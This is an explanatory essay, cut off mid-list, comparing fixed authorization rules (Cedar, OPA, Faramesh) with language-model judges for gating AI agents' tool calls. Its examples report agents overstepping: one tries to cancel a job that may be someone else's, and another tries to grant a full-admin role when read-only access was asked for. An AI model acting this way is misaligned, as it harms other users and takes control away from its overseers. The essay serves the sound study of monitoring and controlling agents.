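# Language models versus fixed rules for authorization and scheduling decisions in systems that control AI agents

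## What authorization and scheduling decisions are, and two ways to make them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action as a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or use an outside service. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input before the next proposal. Before a tool call takes effect, the software must decide whether to allow it, which is called authorization. When several agents or people share the same machines, the software must also handle scheduling, which means deciding which waiting job runs next, where, and with how much of the shared resource.

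Computer systems have used fixed rules to make authorization and scheduling decisions for decades. A fixed rule is a condition, written in code or a policy language, that always gives the same verdict on the same inputs. Developers can now have a language model make the decision instead. A model used this way, called a model judge, takes in the request and its context and returns a verdict. Some systems combine rules and model judges. There are serious arguments for each arrangement, but they are hard to weigh without knowing what the decisions involve and how rules and models make them.

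### The four parts of a request

Once authentication has established that an actor is, say, the user Mara, authorization determines what Mara may do. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines authorization for US federal agencies as the decision to permit or deny a subject access to the objects in a system.

A request for such a decision has four parts: an actor, an action, a resource and the circumstances. Suppose Mara works on a shared computing cluster and has an agent that looks after her jobs there. A request might look like this:

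```
actor:          agent 17, acting for user mara
action:         cancel
resource:       job 4127 (owner: mara, state: running)
circumstances:  Tuesday 14:05, from the internal network
```

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the same four parts under the names subject, action, resource and context. The standard, which the OpenID AuthZEN working group finished in January 2026, requires a type and an identifier for both the subject and the resource. The caller may add other properties, such as a department or an IP address, and may omit the context.

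Agents make it harder to identify who is acting. Hu and colleagues allow for actors that are not people, but hold that every operation by a computer must be on behalf of some person or organization. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines the "principal", the entity that receives authorizations, as the unit of accountability in a computer system. So a request from an agent should name both the agent and the person it acts for. If it names only the agent, the system cannot apply a rule about what Mara owns.

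Deciding is also separate from enforcing. The component that decides is the policy decision point, a term Gazitt and colleagues take from earlier standards. The component that then lets the action through or stops it is the policy enforcement point, or more plainly, the gate. The gate sends the four parts to the decision point, which returns true or false and may add a reason. If one of several evaluations produces an error, its answer defaults to false.

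Gazitt and colleagues leave the policy language and internal design of the decision point out of scope. A developer can therefore put either a policy engine (a program that evaluates fixed rules against a request) or a model judge behind the same gate, and swap one for the other. The gate must remain ordinary code in either case, because a "deny" verdict has no effect if the agent can still run the command.

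### Roles, attributes and refusal by default

The policy states what is allowed, and it can take many forms. The oldest is a list attached to each resource that names everyone who may use it. These lists grow quickly, and Hu and colleagues note that when owners don't remove people from them, users accumulate privileges over time.

Role-based access control replaces the names with job functions. An administrator gives the role "analyst" a set of permissions and then assigns people to the role. This is much easier to manage, until the decision depends on more than a person's job function. Hu and colleagues give the example of medical records that staff may view only from certain places and only after recent privacy training. An administrator would need a separate role for each combination of these conditions, a problem practitioners call "role explosion". Ten job functions, five locations and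 two states of training would require a hundred roles.

Rules in attribute-based access control can set conditions on any recorded attribute of the actor, the resource and the circumstances, so permissions don't have to go through a role. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) gives the example of a small university library with four rules, one of which lets faculty members of the science department borrow journals during opening hours. The system would approve a chemistry professor's request to borrow a journal on a weekday morning because it meets every condition, but would deny the same request at midnight because no rule matches it.

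A policy engine applies such a policy literally. None of the library's four rules lets anybody *view* a journal, so the chemistry professor may take the journal home but may not look at it in the reading room. A librarian presumably wouldn't want this, but the refusal is correct under the policy as written, and the engine will return it every time.

That refusal follows a convention called deny by default, under which the system rejects whatever no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder adopted it as one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still teaching their list to a computer security class four decades after they published it. They argued that mistakes are easier to notice under this default. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused and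 complains. In a system that allows everything except what it lists, a missing entry may go unnoticed because nobody in normal use has a reason to try the action it should have blocked. The argument assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is usually true, but not when the refused action is stopping a job that is filling up a shared disk.

Three more of the principles apply directly to agents. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. A gate that checks a "delete file" tool but lets the agent run any script it has written fails this requirement, because the script can delete files too. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing earlier decisions to save time, because the actor's authority may have changed since.

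*Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with only the permissions their task needs. This mainly limits the damage from an accident. An agent that tidies up Mara's jobs should run with Mara's permissions or fewer, not an administrator's.

The principle of *economy of mechanism* is to keep the design small and simple, because ordinary use does not reveal unwanted access paths and somebody has to find them by inspecting the mechanism line by line. A model judge fits this principle poorly, since it may have billions of parameters and has no lines to inspect. Rules can also fall short of it, since a policy with ten thousand exceptions is much harder to inspect than one with a few dozen rules.

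### What a scheduler decides

A scheduling decision starts from a queue of jobs and a stock of resources, such as processors, memory or an hourly allowance of calls to a model. Hard constraints rule out some choices. For example, a job that needs four graphics processors cannot run on a machine with two. An objective then ranks the remaining choices. It might be to keep the average wait short, give each research group an equal share, or miss as few deadlines as possible.

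Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines, follows this division quite literally when it places a job. Its scheduler first filters out every machine that fails one of the job's requirements. It then scores the machines that are left and picks the highest score. If the filter leaves nothing, the job waits. (The choice of algorithm is a subject of its own, which matters later when language models enter the comparison.)

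A schedule either satisfies its constraints or doesn't, but how well it meets its objective is mostly a matter of degree. For example, one machine might have two jobs to run, one lasting an hour and the other ten hours. If the short job goes first, the waits are zero hours and one hour, an average of half an hour. If the long job goes first, the waits are zero and ten hours, an average of five. But if the long job's owner needs the results in ten hours, only the second order meets that deadline. Both orders are feasible, and which is better depends on how much somebody cares about the deadline compared with the average wait.

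Unlike a scheduling decision, an authorization decision is either right or wrong. For example, the policy either lets Mara cancel job 4127 or it does not. When two machines have equal scores, the Kubernetes scheduler picks one at random. This is harmless because neither machine is a worse choice by that score, but an authorization system that decided doubtful requests at random would be broken.

The contrast usually holds, but not always. Hu and colleagues distinguish the policy an organization states in ordinary language from the digital policy a machine can enforce, and they warn that the ordinary-language version may be ambiguous. If a policy grants access to people with a "need to know", two careful administrators can disagree about a particular request, and there may be no fact that settles who is right. Translating the phrase into fixed rules produces a definite answer for every request,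 but where the phrase is ambiguous, the translator has chosen the answer.

### How a policy engine reaches a verdict

Cedar, a policy language and engine from Amazon Web Services, is a convenient example because its procedure is short. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains it with an imaginary application for shared to-do lists. Many applications write access conditions into the program code as nested "if not" tests, where a programmer can easily leave out a "not". Cedar keeps these conditions in separate rules, and the application queries the engine for a decision.

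Each rule has an effect, either permit or forbid, together with a description of the requests it applies to. The engine first matches: it compares the request with the rules and notes which ones apply. Then it combines the matches, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) gives the whole combining rule in two sentences, which come to this:

```
ALLOW  if at least one permit rule matches
       and no forbid rule matches
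DENY   otherwise
```

In the to-do application, one rule permits any user to create a list, and another forbids interns from creating one. When an intern named Aaron tries to create a list, both rules match. A matching forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so the engine returns a denial. If neither rule had matched, the engine would also have returned a denial, by default.

The order in which the engine considers the rules doesn't affect its decision. Cutler and colleagues designed it to always finish and to always produce the same decision for a given request, set of policies and store of facts about users and resources. The engine evaluates the rules correctly, but a wrong fact or a badly drafted rule can still lead to a wrong decision. If the personnel database wrongly lists Aaron, an intern, as an employee, the engine will reliably let him create lists.

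### How a model judge reaches a verdict

When a language model makes the decision, software gives it a prompt containing the request, some of its context and an instruction to answer. The prompt may also include the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models built to classify messages by interpreting a policy that the developer supplies at the time of the decision. Developers can also train the policy into the model. In *LLMAC*, Zisad (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on synthetic requests with their correct decisions. The resulting model takes a user, an action, a resource and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny" with an explanation. Developers can change a policy in the prompt by editing a paragraph, but changing one trained into the model may require new training data.

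From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose the question is whether to block the action. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sets out how to turn the token probabilities into a score. One adds up the probabilities of all tokens that count as "yes", does the same for "no", and takes the share that belongs to "yes":

```
p(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no))
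```

If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.54 and the "no" tokens 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, then p(yes) is 0.6. Software that picks the more likely answer will block the action, while software that picks randomly in proportion to the two probabilities will block it about 60% of the time. Both methods discard most of the information in the score, since requests scoring 0.51 and 0.99 can both produce a "yes". An operator with access to the score can use that information, for example by blocking every action that scores above 0.2 because wrongly allowing one could do serious harm.

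This picture holds only if the model begins its answer with the verdict, which models do not always do. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) tests a shortcut for judges that compare pairs of items. The shortcut takes the verdict from the first token if that token is a verdict, and otherwise lets the model write out its answer. Across ten test conditions, the judges had to write out an answer in 1,678 of 11,596 cases, about one in seven. Even when the first token looked like a verdict, it did not match the written answer in up to 5.5 percent of pairs, depending on the condition. That discrepancy is small for ranking essays, but at a gate it could mean that the software acts on a different decision from the one the model would have written.

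Many judges reason in prose before giving a verdict, which changes what the probability of that verdict means. The experiments in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) required a judge to fill in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. Across 279 responses, the probability of the verdict it gave never fell below 0.99998, even though the judge was fallible. The reasoning had already committed the judge to an answer, and the verdict repeated it. A near-certain probability from this kind of judge is therefore no evidence that the case was clear, because the decision could have gone the other way earlier, during the reasoning.

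### Misses and false blocks

A gate can be wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate:

```
miss rate         =  actions allowed that should be blocked
                     / all actions that should be blocked

false-block rate  =  acceptable actions blocked
                     / all acceptable actions
```

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the more common statistical names, false-negative rate for misses and false-positive rate for false blocks. The first is a share of the actions that should be blocked and the second a share of the acceptable ones, a difference that matters when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 1,000 tool calls should be blocked, and a judge lets 2 of those through and blocks 5 of the 990 acceptable calls, its miss rate is 20 percent and its false-block rate is about half a percent. Its overall accuracy is 99.3 percent, but a gate that allowed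 every call would reach 99 percent while missing every dangerous action, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a gate.

Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. An operator who lowers the score at which a model judge blocks, or widens a forbid rule, will catch more dangerous actions but also stop more harmless ones. A gate that denies everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Calculating the rates requires knowing which actions should have been blocked, so they suit authorization far better than scheduling. The natural measure for a schedule is how much worse it does on the objective than the best alternative anyone can find.

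### An example: "cancel my job"

Anthropic's engineers keep an internal log of incidents in which agents overstepped. In one incident on a shared cluster, a user told an agent to "cancel my job," and the agent picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. Anthropic lists this as an action its coding agent's permission system should block, because the job might have been the wrong one or even someone else's.

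Those are two separate dangers, and a fixed rule deals with only one of them. Clusters already have a rule about ownership. In Slurm, a program that manages jobs on shared clusters, only the owner of a job or the system's root user can cancel it, according to SchedMD's *scancel*, the manual page for the cancel command. Where the cluster runs Slurm's accounting database, operators, administrators and the coordinators of a charge account can cancel other people's jobs as well. In pseudocode:

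```
function may_cancel(user, job):
    if user == job.owner:                        return ALLOW
    if user is root:                             return ALLOW
    if user.role in {operator, administrator}:   return ALLOW
    if user is coordinator of job.account:       return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

The first test compares attributes, the third looks up a role, and the last line is deny by default. Now suppose that Mara, an ordinary user, mentioned "the train-small run" earlier in her session, and that three jobs are running:

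| Job | Name | Owner | Verdict when Mara's agent asks to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4127 | train-small-v2 | mara | allow |
| 4131 | train-small-v3 | mara | allow |
| 4140 | train-small | deniz | deny |

The closest match by name is job 4140, which belongs to Deniz. If the agent tries to cancel it, the rule denies the request, however the agent phrases it and however confident its reasoning was. This protection depends on the agent acting under Mara's identity. An agent running under an operator's account would pass the third test and could cancel Deniz's job, which is the kind of accident least privilege is meant to prevent.

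The rule can't determine which of her own two jobs Mara meant to cancel. It correctly returns "allow" for either, because she owns both and is entitled to cancel them. Its inputs don't include what she meant, and by the time the request reaches the gate it reads "cancel job 4127", with no trace of her vague wording. More rules could be added to check with her first. SchedMD documents an option that asks for confirmation before each cancellation, and a few lines of code could count Mara's running jobs and ask her which one she means whenever there is more than one. Such a rule can detect that there are two candidates, but it can't determine which one she had in mind.

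A language model can try to infer which job Mara means. If she wrote ten minutes ago that she had submitted the third version with a typo in its settings, a model that has the conversation in its input can connect that remark with job 4131 and will probably be right. Without such a remark, the model has only the names to work from and may still produce an answer. If it chooses job 4127, which may have been running for thirty hours, Mara loses that computing time even though the tool call looks normal.

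The agent has to choose a job, but a model judge at the gate only has to decide whether Mara's words cover that choice. Given her message along with the tool call, the judge can block the call because "my job" could mean either job, which is the outcome Anthropic wants. It can also read "cancel my job" as consent to whichever job the agent picked. In that case, the judge has approved the agent's wrong guess, and the ownership rule has correctly returned "allow".

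## The case for fixed rules as the decider

In a short December 2025 essay, *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity, calls it a "category error" to have a language model decide who may do what. An authorization decision settles a question of authority, and a model's ability to produce plausible language doesn't qualify it to do that.

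The essay's example is an application that answers questions about sensitive documents. A developer could use the prompt to tell the model to summarize only the documents the user is entitled to see. The model will usually comply, but the restricted documents are already in its input, and only its own behavior keeps them out of the answer. In Windley's design, authorization finishes before the prompt is built. The decision point rules on the user's request, then the software retrieves only the documents the ruling permits and builds the prompt from those, so the model receives no restricted documents that it could leak.

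This argument is strong against putting access rules in the prompt of the model that does the work. It is weaker against a separate model judge, because ordinary code enforces the judge's verdict, so a "deny" stops the tool call. Windley can still object that language models are neither deterministic nor consistent, and that authority has to be both. The case for fixed rules over a model judge therefore depends on how much consistency matters in authorization decisions.

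Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that checks agents' actions before they run. *ADR 0004* (26 March 2026), a short record of a design decision and the reasons for it, rules out placing a language model in the toolkit's allow-or-deny loop. Microsoft's developers wanted a check that people could test and audit and that stayed safe when something failed, so its verdicts could not depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability".

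Testing is probably the best of these reasons. Someone who maintains the ownership rule on Mara's cluster can write a test in which her agent asks to cancel Deniz's job and the engine must refuse. If the test passes, the deployed engine will refuse that request every time, as long as the rules and the facts stay the same. A passing test of a model judge is weaker evidence, because the model may decide differently on the next run. How often that happens has to be measured, and a later section discusses it.

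If the gate calls a model that another company hosts, the operator must either stop every agent or let actions through unchecked during an outage at that company. A policy engine avoids this dependence because it can run on the same machine as the gate. But a team can also avoid it by running a small judge model on its own hardware.

The record also puts the delay from model-based guards at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit a week later and advertised enforcement in under a millisecond. The developers acknowledged that any nuanced reasoning about free text has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the policies or review the results of "shadow mode", in which the engine records its decisions without enforcing them.

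### How two policy engines evaluate a request

Cedar's engine first narrows the permit and forbid rules to those that could match a request. For a request from Mara about job 4127, it selects the rules that apply to Mara, one of her groups or anyone, and to that job, something that contains it or any resource. It then turns each selected rule into a single true-or-false expression and evaluates it against the stored facts. It returns the verdict and the identifiers of the rules that determined it.

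Sometimes an expression in a rule has no value, for example when the rule reads a job's "project" attribute and the job has none. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the engine then ignores the rule. This is safe for a permit rule, because ignoring it can only take a permission away, but ignoring a forbid rule can allow the action it was meant to stop. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance by checking the rules against a declared list of the kinds of actors, resources and attributes that exist. Cutler and colleagues left its use optional, which seems risky for anyone who relies on forbid rules.

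Open Policy Agent, usually shortened to OPA, is a more general engine, and Microsoft's toolkit accepts rules for either. The calling software sends OPA a query with some structured data, called the input. OPA evaluates the query against the input, its stored data and a set of rules in a language called Rego. A version of the cluster's ownership rule could look like this:

```
package cluster

default allow := false

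allow if {
    input.action == "cancel"
    data.jobs[input.job].owner == input.user
}
```

Both lines inside the braces must be true, and a second "allow" rule would add another way to qualify. If Mara's agent asks to cancel a job that is missing from the stored data, the lookup finds nothing and the result is "undefined", which is different from false in Rego. The "default" line turns that into a refusal. Without it, OPA would return no result, and the calling code would have to handle the empty answer.

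Even with that line, a policy can allow something it should deny. One example in Open Policy Agent's documentation inspects a list of servers and allows a configuration if it counts zero violations. If the caller misspells the name of the field that holds the list, OPA finds no servers and therefore no violations, so it returns "allow". OPA has followed its rules exactly, and it will return the same result for the next request with the same misspelling.

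### Proving something about every request

Tests cover only the requests that somebody thought to try. A policy in a restricted language like Cedar allows a stronger kind of check, and AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates it on a photo-sharing application. Slightly simplified, the application has one rule:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
when {
    resource.owner == principal ||
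    (resource.isImage && !resource.private)
};
```

Owners may view their own files, and anyone may view an image that isn't private. Now a developer splits this into three rules that are easier to read. The first permits owners to view their files, the second permits everyone to view images, and the third forbids viewing private files. The new version looks equivalent. To check, write *o* for "the user is the owner", *i* for "the file is an image" and *p* for "the file is private":

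```
original:    o or (i and not p)
rewritten:   (o or i) and not p
```

For a public photo, both lines reduce to *o or i*. For a private photo, the original line reduces to *o*, while the rewritten line is always false. The two disagree whenever owners try to view their own private photos, because the new forbid rule denies them access.

A person could check all eight combinations of three yes-or-no facts by hand, but real policies compare names, numbers and group memberships, which produce too many cases to list. Cedar's analysis tool instead translates the two versions into a formula that is true for exactly those requests that they decide differently. It passes the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Any values it finds describe a request on which the versions differ. If there are none, the versions agree on every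 possible request. The developer gets this result after deleting the forbid rule and adding "unless the file is private" to the rule about images.

Cutler and colleagues kept features such as general loops out of Cedar partly so that this translation would work for every valid policy. On their example policies, translating and solving together took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

The same analysis applies to rules about agents' tool calls. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a shop's agent may grant bulk discounts, except on limited editions. An administrator adds a condition so that the exception covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports the new policy as more permissive, although the extra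 condition could look like a tightening. A developer who edits the prompt of a model judge has no comparable check. They can test the new prompt on many requests, but they can't establish that it gives the same verdicts as the old one on all the others.

Cedar's developers have also used Lean, a programming language and proof checker, to prove properties of the engine itself. They proved that the engine's verdicts always follow the rule for combining permits and forbids, and that the step that narrows the set of rules never drops one that would have matched. They also proved that a rule that passes the validator will not fail because of a missing attribute, provided the stored facts fit the declared types. In 2024, the proof that the translation into formulas is correct existed only on paper. AWS announced a Lean version in June 2025.

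These proofs cover a model of Cedar written in Lean, but customers run a separate engine written in Rust. The developers give both the same random policies and requests and compare the answers, which had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. The Rust engine is therefore very thoroughly tested but has not itself been proven correct. A solver also cannot establish that a policy is the one the organization wanted, because it can only compare the policy with another policy or a written property.

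### Same action, same policy, same state

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, gives the demand for consistency a precise form. Faramesh is a system that authorizes agents' actions just before they run, and its verdicts must satisfy

```
Eval_j(A, P, S) = Eval_k(A, P, S)    for any two evaluations j and k
```

where *A* is the action, *P* the set of policies and *S* the state of the system. A verdict may change when an administrator edits the policy or when a budget runs out, because then *P* or *S* is different. Asking again must never change it.

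Some of Faramesh's other features follow from this condition. The engine can permit, deny or defer an action, and a deferred action waits for a person. The person's approval becomes part of *S*, and the engine evaluates the action again. Fatmi advises against network calls during evaluation, since a remote service could return something that isn't part of *A*, *P* or *S*. If the engine can't reach a decision, it denies the action. In a benchmark on one workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds.

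A gate can satisfy the condition and still decide badly, for example by refusing everything or applying a wrong rule. The condition also depends heavily on what counts as the same action. Fatmi gives an example of three proposals to put a payments service into production: a plain sentence, a tool call that uses the word "deploy", and another that uses "release". Faramesh has to convert all three into one standard form before evaluating them, or a rule about deploying will not apply to the call that uses "release". A developer can list equivalent words for structured tool calls, but a plain sentence needs interpretation, and a fixed program will handle only the phrasings its developers anticipated.

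Oracle's engineers face the same difficulty with a prototype built on the principle that "an agent never approves its own action". In their example, a user asks for this month's sales report, and the prototype fixes that request as the agent's task. The agent may read the report but not delete it, even though the user could, because deletion is outside the task. A second, independent check, an ordinary fixed rule in OPA, stops the agent from reading another team's private report. The first check works only if something has already translated the user's request into a set of permitted actions, and an imprecise translation would weaken the protection.

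Fatmi treats whether an agent has understood its user as outside Faramesh's scope. If Faramesh applied only the ownership rule, it would let Mara's agent cancel the wrong one of her two jobs.

### Four gates on an airline's bookings

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how fixed rules affect an agent's behavior. It used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The agent's instructions include the policy, but its tools don't enforce it. If the agent tries to cancel a ticket that the policy makes non-cancellable, the booking system cancels it.

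With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78 percent of the observed failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error. An operator reading the log would see a polite conversation and an apparently completed task.

The remedy was four short checks in code that run before any change to the database. The first blocks cancellations that the fare, timing and insurance rules don't allow. The second blocks baggage updates that charge incorrectly or remove bags against the policy, and the third blocks any change to the number of passengers. The fourth stops the agent from changing a record it hasn't read. Each check uses the proposed tool call and the current database to either allow the call or reject it with a reason. After a rejection, the agent can try something else.

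Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts (29.6 percent) without the gates and 105 (42.0 percent) with them. A replication with different random seeds and 15 attempts per task found a rise of 12.3 percentage points. The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, as one would expect if the gates caused it. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts in 26 percent of tasks with the gates, compared with 8 percent without them.

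A stronger model still needed the checks. With the same four gates, GPT-5.2, a frontier model in late 2025 that has since been superseded, rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. However, the gates blocked a proposed change in 43 of the 250 attempts, so the problem persisted with GPT-5.2.

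They then audited each gate by comparing the actions it blocked with the correct solution to the task. They also audited a fifth candidate, a rule about basic economy fares that they had left out of the main experiment. The last column gives, for each gate, the change in success in percentage points when they removed it from the set of five.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Share correct | Effect of removal |
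|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Because it was deterministic, it would have kept blocking the same legitimate changes if nobody had checked. But an audit like this one can trace the false blocks to a few lines of code, which someone can then correct.

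Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. It was never wrong, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only two points, compared with a gain of twelve, and differences of a few points are within the noise of an experiment this size. The audit provides good evidence that this gate was the most useful of the five, but weaker evidence that it produced nearly all of the gain.

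Even when a gate correctly blocks an action, the agent may still fail the task. In one task, a gate kept blocking gpt-4o-mini, which never found an acceptable alternative and failed all five attempts. Gates also add little where tools already enforce the policy. In the retail part of the benchmark, where tools do enforce it, successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64 attempts with gates, largely because a faulty gate rejected corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

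If a gate crashes, the software lets the tool call through, contrary to the usual advice and to Fatmi's requirement that the system refuse by default. This design choice keeps buggy gates from wrongly blocking calls, which is reasonable in an experiment about task success.

The main limitation for the larger argument is that the experiment includes no model judge. It compares an agent that has gates with an agent that only has instructions. The result is good evidence that an agent shouldn't police itself, but it doesn't show whether a judge reading the same policy and database would have caught the same cancellations or avoided the 40 baggage errors. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

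### Facts that nobody recorded

The airline gates worked because the database held everything they needed: the fare, the time of booking, the insurance. The standard objection to fixed rules is that much of what makes an action acceptable is never recorded in a form a rule can use. (Writing and maintaining rules for many such cases also costs money, which is a separate matter.)

Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, criticize Cedar and similar engines for basing decisions on who is asking. This leaves them open to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it for someone who lacks it. For example, an agent that runs under an operator's account could cancel Deniz's job for Mara, who isn't allowed to cancel it. Zagidulin and Caballero prefer capabilities, which are credentials that name both the resource and the permitted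 action. Mara could give her agent a credential that only allows it to cancel job 4131, but she would have to choose the job first. Both sides of this dispute favor fixed rules, because software checks a capability as mechanically as it evaluates a Cedar policy.

Windley's *Agentic AI and Dynamic Authorization* (March 2026) argues that a single approval at the start isn't enough for an agent, because the safety of each step depends on what has already happened. It still proposes a deterministic engine, but one that runs before every step and takes earlier steps into account, so the engine needs a record of those steps.

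Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules that depend on earlier events by replaying logs from published security benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against logical formulas. Their five general rules each require earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing the settings of a device or system. No agent ran during the study, so it measures what the rules would have flagged, not how an agent would have reacted.

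In the AgentDojo benchmark, the general rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but also 29.3 percent of the benchmark's harmless runs. They flagged 71.8 percent of the chains in STAC, a collection of harmful sequences made of ordinary-looking steps. A gate that interrupted three in ten legitimate tasks would be unusable, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

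The paper attributes the false alarms to the logs, and the evidence supports this. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start. A rule that forbids payment without approval therefore flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the general rules caught 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs, because making payments is a banking agent's main job. None of the benchmarks recorded real times, so a rule such as "the consent must be less than 24 hours old" could not be tested on them.

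Where the logs did contain some history, a better rule could use it. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in earlier account data:

```
flag  if  transfer(p)  and not  earlier known_payee(p)
```

With the new rule, false alarms on GPT-4o's banking runs fell from 44 to 24 percent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs. Across all the models there were 700, and the rule removed 75 false alarms without adding any. Misleading content in the logs could make the first versions of this rule and a similar one about email recipients miss 94 to 99 percent of the runs they would otherwise have flagged. A stricter version reduced that figure to zero in the cases tested.

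So some of the objection is about what logs record. In τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark, the agent must ask the customer before it changes anything, and 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contain an explicit permission before the change. Kekatos and colleagues propose that logs record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after. Software that runs agents has this information at the moment of the tool call and could store it with little extra work. But an approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

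Better logs would not make the rules accurate in every case. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled records of agent behavior, the five general rules flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records, along with 16.3 percent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harms such as privacy leaks, misinformation or dangerous advice, where the log already contains the full text of the offending message and the harm depends on its meaning.

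## The case for a language model as the decider

Whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends on what its user asked for in ordinary language, and a policy engine can't interpret that request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A fixed rule could forbid that role, but it would also stop an administrator who wanted to grant it. The action was wrong because it went far beyond the request, and a language model can compare the two.

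Without a model, the system usually asks the user when its rules don't settle a request. A model would have difficulty deciding better than a careful user, but someone who has answered two hundred prompts in a day may no longer read them, and may write a very broad rule to make them stop. Supporters of model judges argue that a model should be compared with a tired user and an over-broad rule, so it can be worth having even if it makes a fair number of mistakes.

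### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 percent of these prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures and 97 percent according to its August figures.

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they were willing to refuse. But people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, and the comparison doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approved.

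Settings files are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. A narrow rule, such as one covering only a project's tests, would be sensible. But 5 percent of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because the agent can run any command from a Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off.

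Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed all commands beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed the agent to start another Codex session in "YOLO" mode, which turns off approval prompts.

Both companies sell a replacement for the prompts they criticize, but independent researchers describe similar behavior. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so awareness of the danger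 doesn't seem to be enough. (The survey relies on what people said about themselves, and its sample isn't representative of developers in general.)

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the software approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

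The same evidence could also support fewer prompts, clearer prompts or tighter fixed limits on what an agent can reach, so it does not show that a model should take over. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The usual way to bound an agent is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can use. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

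### Auto mode step by step

On 25 March 2026, Anthropic described another option, called auto mode, in which a model judge answers the prompts in the user's place. Anthropic calls this model the classifier. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sets out a fixed order for reaching a decision, in which the first step that applies settles the matter. With some exceptions left out, it looks like this:

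```
1. the action matches an allow, ask or deny rule
                       -> allow it, ask the user, or deny it
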